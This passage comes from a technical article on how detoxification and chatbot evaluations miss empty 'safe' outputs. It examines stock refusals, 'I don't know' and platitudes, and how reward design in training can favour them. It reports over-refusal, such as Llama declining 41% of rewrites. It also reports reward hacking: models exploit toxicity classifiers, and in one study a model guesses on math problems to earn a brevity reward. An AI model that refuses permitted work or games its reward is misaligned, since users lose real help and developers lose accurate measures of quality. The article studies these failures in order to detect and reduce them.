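| Translation baseline | 0.802 | 0.844 | 0.68 |
| Marked toxic words | 0.899 | 0.676 | 0.61 |
| Marked toxic words and classifier | 0.922 | 0.604 | 0.56 |

Style accuracy improved at each step, while similarity fell by more. The last column is only a rough guide because it multiplies averages, but it suggests the final system was worse overall in English than the baseline. The final system's higher published J score (0.612, against 0.495 for the baseline) doesn't contradict this, because the two scores aren't comparable. The first uses xCOMET and covers all languages, while the second uses ChrF and covers only English.

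The classifier can't have caused the whole decline in similarity, because most of it came before Lai-Lopez and colleagues added the second pass. Their system sometimes repeated part of its instructions, which would also lower similarity.

An average similarity of 0.604 doesn't show how many outputs were empty. If good rewrites scored 0.85 and stock replies 0.15, about 35% of outputs would have to be stock replies to produce that average. A moderate loss of meaning in every output could produce the same average. Sorting the outputs by similarity and reading the lowest ones would quickly show which had happened.

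A low J score in one language can be a similar warning. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* examined 150 of its system's outputs in each language and found that about 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless. Amharic also had the system's lowest J, at 0.446, compared with 0.734 for English. Other systems also scored poorly in Amharic, where the best score was 0.491, so a low J is a reason to read the outputs but doesn't identify the fault.

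### Language-model judges

A language model can compare what two texts claim rather than how close their embeddings are, so it should be better at recognising a platitude. How well this works depends on what it is asked. Protasov and colleagues asked their judges separately whether the output was fluent, which of the two texts was more toxic, and whether both had the same meaning. "I don't know" would do well on the first two questions, so the judges could catch it only on the third.

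On that question, the judges were not clearly better than embeddings. In six of the nine languages, the weighted similarity score agreed with people more closely than any of the six prompted language models did. This seems to contradict Pauli and colleagues, but they tested planted errors designed so that staying close to the source was not a good sign. In the outputs of real systems, it mostly is. Mukherjee and colleagues also found cases where embeddings did better. In Hindi detoxification, embedding similarity correlated at 0.59 with human ratings of content, against 0.46 for GPT-4.

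The choice of judge also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, reached a correlation of only 0.18 with overall ratings of English detoxification. After Protasov and colleagues trained the same model on human ratings, it did well on content in most languages.

The competition used a judge of this kind, and some of its results look odd. In French, the human rewrites scored 0.724, lower than 25 of the 31 other entries. Yet when Dementieva and colleagues had a different language model check those rewrites, it rated 96% as inoffensive and only 3.3% as losing content. The fluency term compares outputs with the human rewrites, so the low score probably came from how the judge rated toxicity or meaning. If the judge preferred text milder than a human rewrite, it would share some of the bias of a toxicity classifier.

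Judges can also describe what went wrong. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the request, a correct answer and a failed output, and asked it for the most important problem. GPT-4o then grouped similar problems and counted them. Its explanation matched a human annotator's for 77.8% of 36 failed detoxification outputs. Its report included categories for refusals and for commentary added to the rewrite, which nobody had listed in advance. In one case, it recognised that the model had scolded the writer instead of rewriting the sentence.

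This helps identify the kind of empty answer a rewriter produces, but it doesn't measure how many the judge would miss, because Chirkova and colleagues used only outputs already known to be faulty. A second language model decided whether the explanations matched, and models of that class agreed with people on 85–90% of such decisions.

### Replies with no source text

J doesn't apply to chatbots because a good reply need not resemble the message it answers. If a user asks, "Why did the update delete my files?", a helpful reply might be "The installer clears the old folder, so look in the backup directory." The reply "You want to know why the update deleted your files" answers nothing, but it would get a higher similarity score because its wording is much closer to the question.

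Distinct-n, length and refusal detectors work without a source text, but they can't show whether a reply is relevant and specific. The mutual-information score from 2016 measures both because it is higher for replies that fit the given message better than they fit other messages. An unrelated remark about museum opening hours therefore scores as low as "I don't know". But repeating the question would score well, so this measure needs a separate check for new information.

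A matching test applies the same idea without probabilities. A judge sees a reply and four messages, and picks the message that prompted the reply. For "I don't know", the judge should be right about 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance. All four messages should be on the same topic, because otherwise "Updates can be frustrating, and everyone has an opinion" would be easy to match to the only message about an update.

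It is less certain how reliably judges recognise generic replies. Pauli and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues, and Protasov and colleagues all measured agreement across whole test sets, and a judge could show high overall agreement while accepting most platitudes. Developers can test for this by mixing known stock replies with the real ones and counting how many the judge accepts. They should also ask the judge about specificity separately, since a reply can be sensible without being specific, as many of GenericBot's were.

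## How do human ratings of fluency, coherence and informativeness catch it?

Human raters can catch an empty answer, but usually only if asked whether it says anything specific. "I don't know" can get full marks for fluency and coherence, because those ratings detect gibberish and irrelevance.

### How each output should rate

Suppose raters see each output next to the comment about the update that deletes saved files, and rate the output from 0 (fails) to 2 (good). The ratings in the table are illustrative.

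| Output | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Meaning preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Toxic near-copy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "I don't know." | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with offensive content." | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Updates can be frustrating, and everyone has an opinion." | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "The museum opens at nine on Sundays." | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
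| "Saved whoever it update files this shipped deletes." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word salad fails on fluency, and the museum sentence fails on coherence. If the rater reads "I don't know" as a chatbot's reply, it fails only on informativeness, since people often answer that way. A rater who reads it as a rewrite of the comment may give it 1 for coherence but has no clear reason to give it 0. The platitude does even better because it stays on the topic of updates.

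Averaging the ratings would hide the platitude's lack of information. It scores 2 for fluency, 2 for coherence and 0 for informativeness, an average of 1.3. A clumsy rewrite that still reports the deleted files scores 1, 1 and 2, which gives the same average.

For a rewriter, a question about meaning preservation can replace the questions about coherence and informativeness, since every empty or irrelevant output in the table scores 0 on it. The exception is a source with no claims to keep, and DetoxLLM's raters had separate labels for that case. A chatbot's reply has no source text to compare it with, so raters need to judge both coherence and informativeness.

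Leaving informativeness out of the human ratings also affects automatic scores, because researchers check fluency measures and language-model judges against those ratings. A language-model judge that accepts platitudes can then still match the human ratings perfectly.

### "Null answers" in a paired comparison

Lu and Lam (2024) evaluated informativeness in their detoxification study, *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*. Their method, ToxPrune, prevents a chatbot from choosing certain pieces of words as it writes. They blocked the 404 pieces that the model's tokenizer produces from a public list of 254 toxic words. They tested this on NSFW-3B, a model trained to swear, and on Llama 3.1, whose replies GPT-4 rated as non-toxic even before the pruning.

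Ten annotators with backgrounds in linguistics then compared each pruned model with its original. They judged pairs of replies from 200 sampled conversations, shown in shuffled order without the models' names, and could call a tie. For informativeness, they judged which speaker gave more diverse replies instead of "null answers such as repeated words". The table gives the share of comparisons that the pruned model won.

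| Question | Against NSFW-3B | Against Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 78% | 55% |
| Appropriateness | 77% | 51% |
| Engagingness | 79% | 53% |
| Human-likeness | 76% | 52% |
| Fluency | 50% | 50% |
| Coherence | 50% | 50% |

Informativeness ratings seem to show a difference that fluency and coherence ratings don't. The pruned model won 78 to 22 and 55 to 45 on informativeness, but tied 50 to 50 on fluency both times.

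However, the paper prints the same question for appropriateness, fluency and coherence: "Who is more appropriate given the previous dialogue context?" The same annotators are very unlikely to have favoured the pruned model 77 to 23 on this question, then split evenly when they answered it again about the same replies, so they probably saw different wording from what the paper prints. The form's length also suggests this, because its 1,200 questions don't divide evenly among the seven criteria in the results (the six in the table and toxicity).

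It is unclear which question produced the 50–50 results, so they aren't good evidence that the models were equally fluent or that fluency ratings miss empty replies. Each pair of percentages also adds up to 100 with no separate figure for ties, so 50–50 could mean that the annotators disagreed evenly or that they hardly ever saw a difference.

The informativeness result is more useful because that question has its own wording. But it covers both variety and content, and NSFW-3B's most obvious fault was repeating swear words. In one published example, a user suggests taking up a hobby such as jujitsu or running. NSFW-3B replies that its hobbies are boring and uses the same swear word three times, while the pruned model lists reading mysteries, driving a truck and raising children. The pruned reply is clearly more informative. None of the three published pairs contains a stock reply, so we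 can't tell from the study how annotators would have rated "I don't know", which has no repetition.

Another example shows why informativeness can't replace coherence. When a user says they like horses, NSFW-3B praises horses, with one swear word, and the pruned model replies that it used to find it weird to see people talking to a machine. Lu and Lam mark the pruned model's reply as proper because it isn't toxic. The reply is specific and doesn't repeat itself, so it could win on informativeness, but it has nothing to do with horses.

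They don't report how often the annotators agreed, or how many judgments lie behind each percentage. With only 200 judgments, a 78 to 22 split would be convincing but 55 to 45 would not, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. They report the 55 to 45 split as significant at the 5% level, which takes nearly 400 judgments, so they must have pooled several annotators' answers about the same pairs. The test treats those answers as independent, which they aren't, so the win over Llama is weak evidence.

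A paired comparison also doesn't show how often models give empty answers. If both models output "I don't know" for a fifth of all messages, they tie, and the result looks the same as if neither ever did.

### Three studies that left the question out

Other detoxification studies have asked people about toxicity and quality, but not whether the text conveyed any information. The table compares Kwak and colleagues (2022), *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *CausalDetox*, all of which tested continuations of a prompt.

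| Study | Raters | Sample | Questions | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and colleagues | 45 people | 60 continuations: 20 prompts, three systems | Toxicity, grammar, topic coherence, overall fluency | Stock replies, platitudes |
| Yi and colleagues | Three students | 150 prompts, 50 for each of three rival methods | Which text is less toxic, more fluent, more coherent | Stock replies, platitudes |
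| *CausalDetox* | Two of the authors | 60 prompts | Toxicity, fluency | Stock replies, platitudes, irrelevant sentences |

Kwak and colleagues showed raters the preceding sentence, so a remark about museum hours should have scored badly on coherence, but a platitude on the right topic could get 5 out of 5 for grammar, coherence and fluency. The coherence scale was hard to interpret because its midpoint meant text on a similar topic that was "not fluent". Their detoxifier averaged 3.00, the midpoint, and did not differ significantly from its two rivals. This could mean that most continuations were roughly on topic but badly written, or that some were coherent and others unrelated.

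In this study, 45 people rated the same 20 continuations from each system. This gives a precise average for those texts but does little to reveal a fault that affects one output in 50.

The questions in the study by Yi and colleagues might even favour an empty answer. Raters compared two texts and chose which was less toxic, which was easier to follow, and which better matched the prompt's style and topic. A short platitude could beat a detailed sentence on the first two questions and tie on the third.

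They also made every continuation at least five tokens long. This ruled out blank outputs and "ok", but it kept the study from detecting a model that had learned to stop early, because such a model would have had to write a few more words. One warning sign was an automatic score, distinct-2, which fell on toxic prompts from 0.82 for the original model to 0.74 for their method, the lowest of the ten set-ups they tested. Asking raters about informativeness would have helped show whether the texts also contained less information.

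*CausalDetox* asked the narrowest questions. It told raters to judge fluency "regardless of its content" and to judge each output independently. These instructions are good for measuring fluency, and the scale came with clear examples. But "I don't know", the platitude and the museum sentence would all get the top score of 2, and only the word salad and the blank should get 0.

This matters because the differences were small. The average human toxicity rating fell from 0.240 for the original model to 0.184 for the detoxified one, a difference of about three outputs in 60. Replacing three toxic outputs with "I don't know" would lower the rating by about the same amount. Some labels may also be missing, because two raters who each labelled 60 outputs as 0 or 1 would produce 120 labels, and 0.240 of 120 is 28.8, which is not a whole number.

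Human evaluations ought to be the best evidence of whether the three detoxifiers produced empty text, but the evaluations of these systems don't show that they did and can't rule it out.

### Asking whether a reply is specific

Asking raters whether a reply is specific can help catch empty replies, and chatbot researchers have already used this question. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers rate whether a Google chatbot's replies were sensible and specific. If a user says they love Eurovision and the chatbot replies "Me too", the reply isn't specific, because it would suit many other messages. It becomes specific if the chatbot adds that it loves Eurovision songs.

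Five crowd workers rated each reply, and a reply counted as specific if at least three of them rated it so. Workers couldn't rate a reply as specific if they didn't find it sensible. This rule keeps the museum sentence from counting as specific, because although it has specific details, it makes no sense as a reply to the comment.

The platitude about updates is harder to catch. It would suit almost any complaint about software, but a worker might call it specific because it mentions updates. Thoppilan and colleagues noticed a related weakness. A chatbot asked how to throw a ball could reply that you pick it up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific but unhelpful. They added a third rating, interestingness, for replies that were likely to catch someone's attention or were witty, unexpected or insightful. This rating isn't ideal for detoxification, since a bug report can be dull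 and still useful. A better question is whether a reader learns anything from the reply that the message didn't already contain.

Adiwardana and colleagues introduced the specificity question and built GenericBot to show why it was needed. They averaged the sensibleness and specificity ratings, which gave GenericBot 35% (70% sensible and 0% specific). A chatbot that was sensible 40% of the time and specific 30% of the time would also get 35% but would need very different fixes.

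People find specificity harder to judge than sensibleness. In the study by Adiwardana and colleagues, agreement between workers was 76% for sensibleness and 66% for specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. One person's rating of one reply is therefore unreliable, but an average over many replies can still be informative.

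A reply can be good without being specific, as "Ok" is for many messages. In the same study, human replies were sensible 97% of the time, and their average rating across sensibleness and specificity was 86%, so they were specific only about 75% of the time. A chatbot's specificity score is easier to interpret next to the score for human replies to the same messages.

Human ratings can also miss empty replies when quality and safety are rated on different conversations. Thoppilan and colleagues measured quality on 1,477 mostly everyday conversations, and safety on 1,458 turns from conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot. A chatbot that answered everyday messages well and said "I don't know" to every provocation could do well on both tests. To catch this, raters would have to judge safety and specificity on the same replies.

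*LaMDA* defines informativeness differently, as the share of replies that contain information about the outside world which known sources support. The museum sentence would count if its opening hours were correct. The paper's separate groundedness score covers only replies that make claims about the world. "I don't know" makes no such claim, so a chatbot can repeat it any number of times without lowering that score.

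### A rating protocol

These studies suggest that raters should see the source comment, or the conversation so far, because they can't judge coherence or meaning without it. They should see the outputs in random order, without knowing which system wrote them. They should also rate each output separately, even if the developer wants paired comparisons too, because only separate ratings can show how often a system gives empty answers.

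Each scale needs examples. The table gives a possible set for the running example.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it grammatical and natural? | "Saved whoever it update files this shipped deletes." | "This update very bad, it delete saved files." | "I don't know." |
| Does it fit the comment? | "The museum opens at nine on Sundays." | "Computers are complicated." | "Updates can be frustrating, and everyone has an opinion." |
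| Does it say anything that wouldn't suit most other comments? | "Updates can be frustrating, and everyone has an opinion." | "This update has a bug." | "This update deletes saved files." |
| For a rewrite, does it keep the comment's claims? | "I don't know." | "This update is very bad." | "This update is very bad and releasing it was a serious mistake: it deletes saved files." |

The table uses empty answers as examples of full marks for fluency and coherence because raters who dislike "I don't know" might otherwise mark it down for fluency, and the developer would think the system has a grammar problem. The platitude appears at the top of one scale and the bottom of the next for the same reason.

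The developer should also mix in some planted outputs. These should include stock replies and platitudes with different wording from the examples, such as "Hard to say, really", and some faithful rewrites by people. The planted outputs don't count towards any system's score. They show how often raters notice an empty answer and how often they wrongly flag a good one, and the developer can use both figures to correct the result:

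true rate ≈ (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

For example, suppose raters flag 80% of the planted stock replies, 1% of the human rewrites and 3% of the system's outputs. The estimated share of empty answers is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. If the system's platitudes are subtler than the planted ones, raters will miss more of them and the estimate will be too low.

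An evaluation should report the results for each question separately, along with the share of outputs that raters found both harmless and uninformative. That share is the best direct estimate of how often the system gives a degenerate safe answer.

The developer should also report how well the raters agreed, using a measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. In *CausalDetox*, the two raters agreed on 87% of toxicity labels. About 21% of the labels were "toxic", and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 67% of the time. Kappa is therefore only about 0.6, which is decent but less impressive than 87% sounds.

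### How many outputs to rate

If a share p of a system's outputs is empty, the probability that a random sample of n outputs contains at least one empty answer is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Outputs rated | 1% empty | 2% empty | 5% empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 60 | 45% | 70% | 95% |
| 150 | 78% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

If 2% of outputs are empty, a sample of 60 has a 70% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. A sample of 20 outputs per system, as in the study by Kwak and colleagues, would probably contain none.

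Raters also have to notice the empty answers in the sample. If they notice 70% of them, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 150 falls from 95% to 88%. The lower figure comes from multiplying p by the detection rate before using the formula.

Finding an empty answer is much easier than measuring how common empty answers are. If raters find none in 150 outputs, the true rate could still be about 2%. If they find three, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 6%.

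Comparing two systems takes far more ratings. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, blank outputs rose from 1.1% to 1.7% after detoxification. Raters would need to read at least 6,000 outputs from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. A computer can count blanks automatically, so it makes sense to use human raters for platitudes and stock replies, which are harder to count.

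Empty answers may also be concentrated among certain inputs. Suppose one comment in ten is severely abusive, and a rewriter returns an empty answer to 20% of these comments but to no others. The overall rate is 2%, so a random sample of 60 outputs would contain about one empty answer. A sample of 60 outputs for severely abusive comments would contain about 12. A developer can use both samples, as long as they estimate the overall rate only from the random one.

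## Can training and reranking remove the incentive?

Developers can remove most of the incentive to give empty answers by rewarding similarity to the source as well as low toxicity. But combining the two scores poorly can bring back toxic near-copies or replace "I don't know" with a long platitude.

### Adding or multiplying the scores

In the earlier example with three candidate outputs, the stock reply made up 77% of the outputs when the reward was for low toxicity alone and β was 0.1. Suppose the faithful rewrite has a similarity of 0.85 to the comment, the stock reply 0.15 and the toxic near-copy 1.00. The table uses the same exponential formula, but with a reward that either averages non-toxicity and similarity or multiplies them. All figures are illustrative.

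| Output | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Average | Share with average | Product | Share with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewrite | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.825 | 63% | 0.68 | 97% |
| Stock reply | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 2.5% | 0.15 | 0.2% |
| Toxic near-copy | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 34% | 0.10 | 2.5% |

The average and product rewards both nearly eliminate the stock reply. But with the average, a third of the outputs are toxic, because the near-copy initially made up 85% of outputs and gets a reward of 0.50 for its similarity alone. With the product, perfect similarity can't make up for toxicity.

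Part of this difference comes from scale, because averaging halves both scores, which has the same effect as doubling β. If the developer adds the scores without halving them, the faithful rewrite makes up 96% of the outputs and the near-copy 3%, almost the same as with the product. So a sum can work if the weight and β are well chosen.

Platitudes are harder to remove. If the platitude about updates replaced the stock reply, with a non-toxicity of 0.97 and a similarity of 0.45, it would make up 9% of the outputs when the two scores are averaged and 4% when they are multiplied.

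### Choosing the best of several drafts

A developer can also use a combined score to choose among finished drafts, which is called reranking. Shao and colleagues gave each rewrite the score

λ · (1 − t) + (1 − λ) · s,

where t is its toxicity, s is its similarity to the source and λ is the weight on non-toxicity. They set λ to 0.5. In the example, the faithful rewrite scores highest if λ is between about 0.18 and 0.79. Below that range the near-copy wins, and above it the stock reply wins.

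With λ at 0.5, extra drafts help instead of hurting. Shao and colleagues generated their 18 rewrites of each comment at six temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks words), with three rewrites at each. If the rewriter in the example also wrote 18 drafts, at least one would be faithful 85% of the time, and choosing by the combined score would select it. Choosing by toxicity alone would return the stock reply 60% of the time. But if no draft is faithful, a stock reply still gets a higher combined score than a near-copy, 0.57 to 0.55.

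Shao and colleagues tested what reranking contributed by comparing a single rewrite with the best of three. They also trained GPT2-XL on each set of rewrites and measured each resulting model's toxicity probability.

| Rewriting method | Similarity to source | Toxicity probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, one rewrite | 0.845 | 0.48 |
| Prompt, best of three | 0.866 | 0.48 |
| Toxic words suppressed, one rewrite | 0.847 | 0.26 |
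| Toxic words suppressed, best of three | 0.869 | 0.28 |

Reranking raised similarity by about 0.02 and, when the method also suppressed toxic words, slightly raised toxicity. This could happen if most of the rewrites already had low toxicity scores, so that reranking usually chose between them on similarity, which favours rewrites closer to the abusive original. However, the increase in toxicity is small enough to be due to chance.

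The gain in similarity is also hard to interpret. With the example's scores, replacing stock replies with faithful rewrites for 3% of the comments would raise the average by 0.02, but so would keeping every rewrite slightly closer to the original wording.

### From near-copies to platitudes

The weight can matter even more in training, as Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*. They worked with arguments from online debates and reviews. "Inappropriate" covers excessive emotion and text that is hard to understand, as well as abuse.

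The researchers trained four copies of an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA on about 35,500 inappropriate arguments. The reward was a weighted average of a classifier's appropriateness score and BERTScore, which measured similarity to the original argument, and the weights differed for each copy. The paper's formula attaches these weights to similarity, but the results make sense only if they apply to appropriateness.

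They tested the models on 225 other arguments, which five people also rewrote. Another 15 people rated the rewrites from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, which gave each rewrite a rank from 1 (best) to 6. The published automatic scores for the model before training seem to come from a different set of arguments, so the table omits them.

| Weight on appropriateness | Classifier: appropriate | BERTScore | People: appropriateness | People: meaning kept | Average rank |
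|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| 0.4 | 37% | 0.81 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 0.47 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| 0.6 | 93% | 0.36 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.25 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Human rewrites | 77% | 0.39 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Moving the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 changed the outputs almost completely. The KL penalty was very weak, with a β of about 0.002, so in theory, training should concentrate on whichever kind of output gets the highest reward. A small change in the weight can then change which kind that is.

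At a weight of 0.4, the model mostly corrected spelling and punctuation. One argument was that a "dumb Texan" should be tried for war crimes, and the model kept the insult in its rewrite. At a weight of 1, it mostly replaced the call for a trial with a long platitude about "the importance of international cooperation and solidarity".

Including similarity in the reward didn't always preserve the argument's position. At a weight of 0.6, an argument against abortion became a statement that every woman has the right to decide, and an argument that television is better than books became one that computers are better than television. If a platform posted these rewrites under the original writers' names, they could do more harm than "I don't know" would.

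People preferred the model trained only for appropriateness. They ranked its rewrite first for 45% of the arguments and the human rewrite first for 20%, even though they rated the model lowest for keeping the meaning. Ziegenbein and colleagues point out that the raters judged as readers, and that writers might disagree. So a developer who replaced the toxicity classifier with readers' preferences could still end up training a model to write platitudes.

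### A detoxifier that outscored human rewrites

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, achieved a better balance with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The model writes several rewrites of the same comment, four in this case, and each gets a reward R. The algorithm then calculates how far each reward is from the group's average:

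A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes rewrites with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, while a KL penalty limits drift.

The reward was five times the non-toxicity score plus the similarity score, which is equivalent to a λ of about 0.83. At that weight, the stock reply in the example would get a higher reward than the faithful rewrite (5.10 against 4.85).

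Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify this small advantage. In a group with one faithful rewrite, one stock reply and two near-copies, A is 0.93 for the faithful rewrite and 1.07 for the stock reply, so training encourages both. Once the near-copies disappear, a group might contain three faithful rewrites and one stock reply. A is then 1.73 for the stock reply and −0.58 for each faithful rewrite, although the reward for each kind of reply is the same as before.

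The actual model didn't collapse into stock replies, possibly because the classifier gave most good rewrites a non-toxicity score close to 1. With this reward, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.85 beats the stock reply if its non-toxicity score is above 0.85.

Fine-tuning the model before GRPO probably also helped. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 2,000 human rewrites, after discarding 175 whose similarity to the source was below 0.5. When they kept those 175, the final J score was two points lower.

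The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on 671 comments from ParaDetox. Scores are out of 100, and similarity and fluency exclude refusals.

| Version | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 58.3 | 52.4 | 99.0 | 30.2 |
| GRPO alone | 78.1 | 70.2 | 96.9 | 52.7 |
| Fine-tuning on all the human rewrites | 86.1 | 83.1 | 93.1 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning on a fifth of them, then GRPO | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
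| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |

The drop in refusals is good evidence that a combined reward can discourage empty answers. With the prompt alone, Llama refused to rewrite 278 of the 671 comments, or 41%. GRPO alone reduced this to 99, or 15%, and the paper lists no refusals for the model that had both kinds of training.

Similarity also separates this model from DetoxLLM's, which had nearly the same style accuracy, at 95.4, but a similarity of only 59.2.

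Nearly all of the model's lead over the human rewrites in J comes from the similarity score, which is lower when a person expresses a complaint in quite different words. The higher J therefore doesn't mean the model writes better than people.

The model's lead over other systems also depends on the weight given to non-toxicity. When Yu and colleagues multiplied non-toxicity by 1, 3 or 7 instead of 5, J was between 67.2 and 67.5, below the 67.8 scored by an older model from the ParaDetox team. They compared the weights using the same test scores as the main results, so if they used that comparison to choose 5, the final score is slightly inflated.

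### Testing with scores the model wasn't trained on

If the same measure is used for both reward and testing, a model may score high only because it has learned to exploit that measure. Yu and colleagues used different classifiers and embedding models for training and testing, which is better than reusing the same ones. But the test models were of the same kinds as the reward models, so they could share weaknesses, and they report no human ratings.

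Ziegenbein and colleagues used BERTScore for both purposes, but their human ratings provide a separate check. The geometric mean of the ratings for appropriateness, meaning and fluency was higher for the model before training (3.57) than for any of the four trained versions (3.29 to 3.46). Training with equal weights lowered all three ratings, although it slightly improved the model's average rank. This version would have appeared to be the best if judged by the automatic scores alone.

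Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues (2023) tested for this problem in *STEER* by changing the measures. They trained a model to rewrite text in any of 11 styles, such as Shakespeare's or the Bible's, and judged each rewrite by the product of its style, fluency and similarity scores. They then rescored the outputs with a different fluency classifier, a different similarity model and a newly trained style classifier.

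| System | Measures used in training | New measures |
|---|---|---|
| STEER | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| STRAP, an earlier style-transfer system | 14.6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-3 with ten examples | 14.7 | 11.0 |

STEER's score fell by 14% under the new measures, but that alone doesn't show that it had exploited the original ones, because GPT-3's score fell by 25% even though it wasn't trained on them. STEER's large lead under the new measures is reassuring.

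The check has a weakness. The new style classifier was trained on the same data as the old one and differed only in its random starting point, so both would probably misclassify the same texts. A stronger check for a detoxifier would use a different kind of measure, such as human ratings of informativeness.

Hallinan and colleagues also found that a product of scores isn't necessarily the best training signal. They labelled each output with its scores so that the model learned what high-scoring text looked like. After the same amount of training, the model reached an overall score of 27.4 with separate labels for style, fluency and similarity, compared with 19.9 when the product was the only label. Similarity was 71.5 with separate labels and 62.6 with the product. A low product doesn't show whether the output lost the meaning or failed to change the style.

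### When a smaller weight doesn't help

Li, Woo and colleagues found in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026) that combined rewards can fail even when each reward is reasonable. They trained models to solve mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. "Solved" means that at least one of four attempts was correct.

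| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 310 | 12% |
| Equal sum | 22% | 9 | 21% |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21% | 9 | 20% |
| Reward only if correct and short | 22% | 9 | 21% |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58% | 175 | 33% |

With three of the combined rewards, the model stopped working through the problems and guessed instead. In math, a guess works like "I don't know" because it reliably earns the easy reward.

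Reducing the weight on brevity to 10% didn't prevent this, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. On a hard problem, all the answers in a group may be wrong, so they differ only in whether they earn the brevity reward. The division then cancels the weight, and a short wrong answer gets the same advantage whether brevity counts for 50% or 10%. A detoxifier could have the same problem with comments it never manages to rewrite faithfully.

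Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short is the same as multiplying the correctness and brevity rewards, since each is 0 or 1. This reward failed because only 0.3% of the original model's answers met both conditions, and guessing was an easy way to raise that figure.

A detoxifier trained on a product of scores could fail for a similar reason if the toxicity classifier gives every faithful rewrite a low non-toxicity score, for instance because the comment names a social group. In the running example, if the faithful rewrite's non-toxicity fell from 0.80 to 0.50, its product would be 0.43, just below the platitude's 0.44.

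The most successful combination scored a wrong answer 0, a correct but long answer 0.5, and a correct and short answer 1. Similarly, a rewrite could score 0 if it lost the comment's claims and (1 + non-toxicity) / 2 if it kept them. The stock reply would then score 0, the faithful rewrite 0.90, and the near-copy 0.55. At β = 0.1, stock replies would almost disappear, but near-copies would still make up 20% of the outputs.

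Li and colleagues' method treats one goal as more important than the other, but a detoxifier has to both keep the meaning and remove the abuse. They leave tasks with several main goals to future work. They tested the method on mathematics and programming, so we don't yet know how well it works for detoxification.

### Relevant replies when there is no meaning to keep

Similarity to the source is the wrong goal when a chatbot's draft has no meaning worth keeping. In an example from *SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a user asks for something delicious to eat and the chatbot recommends cockroaches. A faithful rewrite would still recommend them, but politely. A better reply says there is plenty of good food, which fits the question without preserving the draft.

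To train a rewriter for such cases, Zhang and colleagues had annotators write safe alternatives to about 27,000 unsafe replies in Chinese conversations. They told the annotators to avoid replies that might end the conversation, such as "Ok". Some alternatives were still evasive, including one in which the speaker claimed to have no opinion and suggested changing the subject.

The rewriter receives both the user's message and the unsafe draft. On drafts from four chatbots, it reduced unsafe replies by 60% to 68%. A version that didn't receive the user's message left 21% to 59% more unsafe replies, so including the message helped with safety as well as relevance.

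Zhang and colleagues then trained the rewriter further with a safety classifier as the reward. The classifier took the conversation into account, but the reward did not measure relevance or informativeness. They knew the rewriter might learn to say "I don't know", so they asked five people to rate 100 replies from 1 to 5.

| Replies | Unsafe, according to people | Informativeness | Coherence | Fluency |
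|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' drafts | 92.6% | 2.85 | 2.27 | 3.27 |
| Rewritten replies | 36.5% | 2.75 | 2.29 | 3.25 |
| Rewritten replies, with further training on safety | 9.7% | 2.79 | 2.39 | 3.38 |

Safety improved greatly without a collapse in informativeness, so a reward for safety alone doesn't always produce empty answers. The rewriter had already learned from specific human replies, and a KL penalty discouraged drift from the starting model. The extra training was also brief, using fewer than 1,300 examples and about 20 minutes on one processor. Longer training might have given a different result.

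The averages could also hide a few stock replies. If the informativeness score had dropped from 2.85 to the minimum of 1 for 5% of the replies, the average would have fallen by only 0.09, about as much as it actually fell after rewriting.

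## When is a non-answer the right output?

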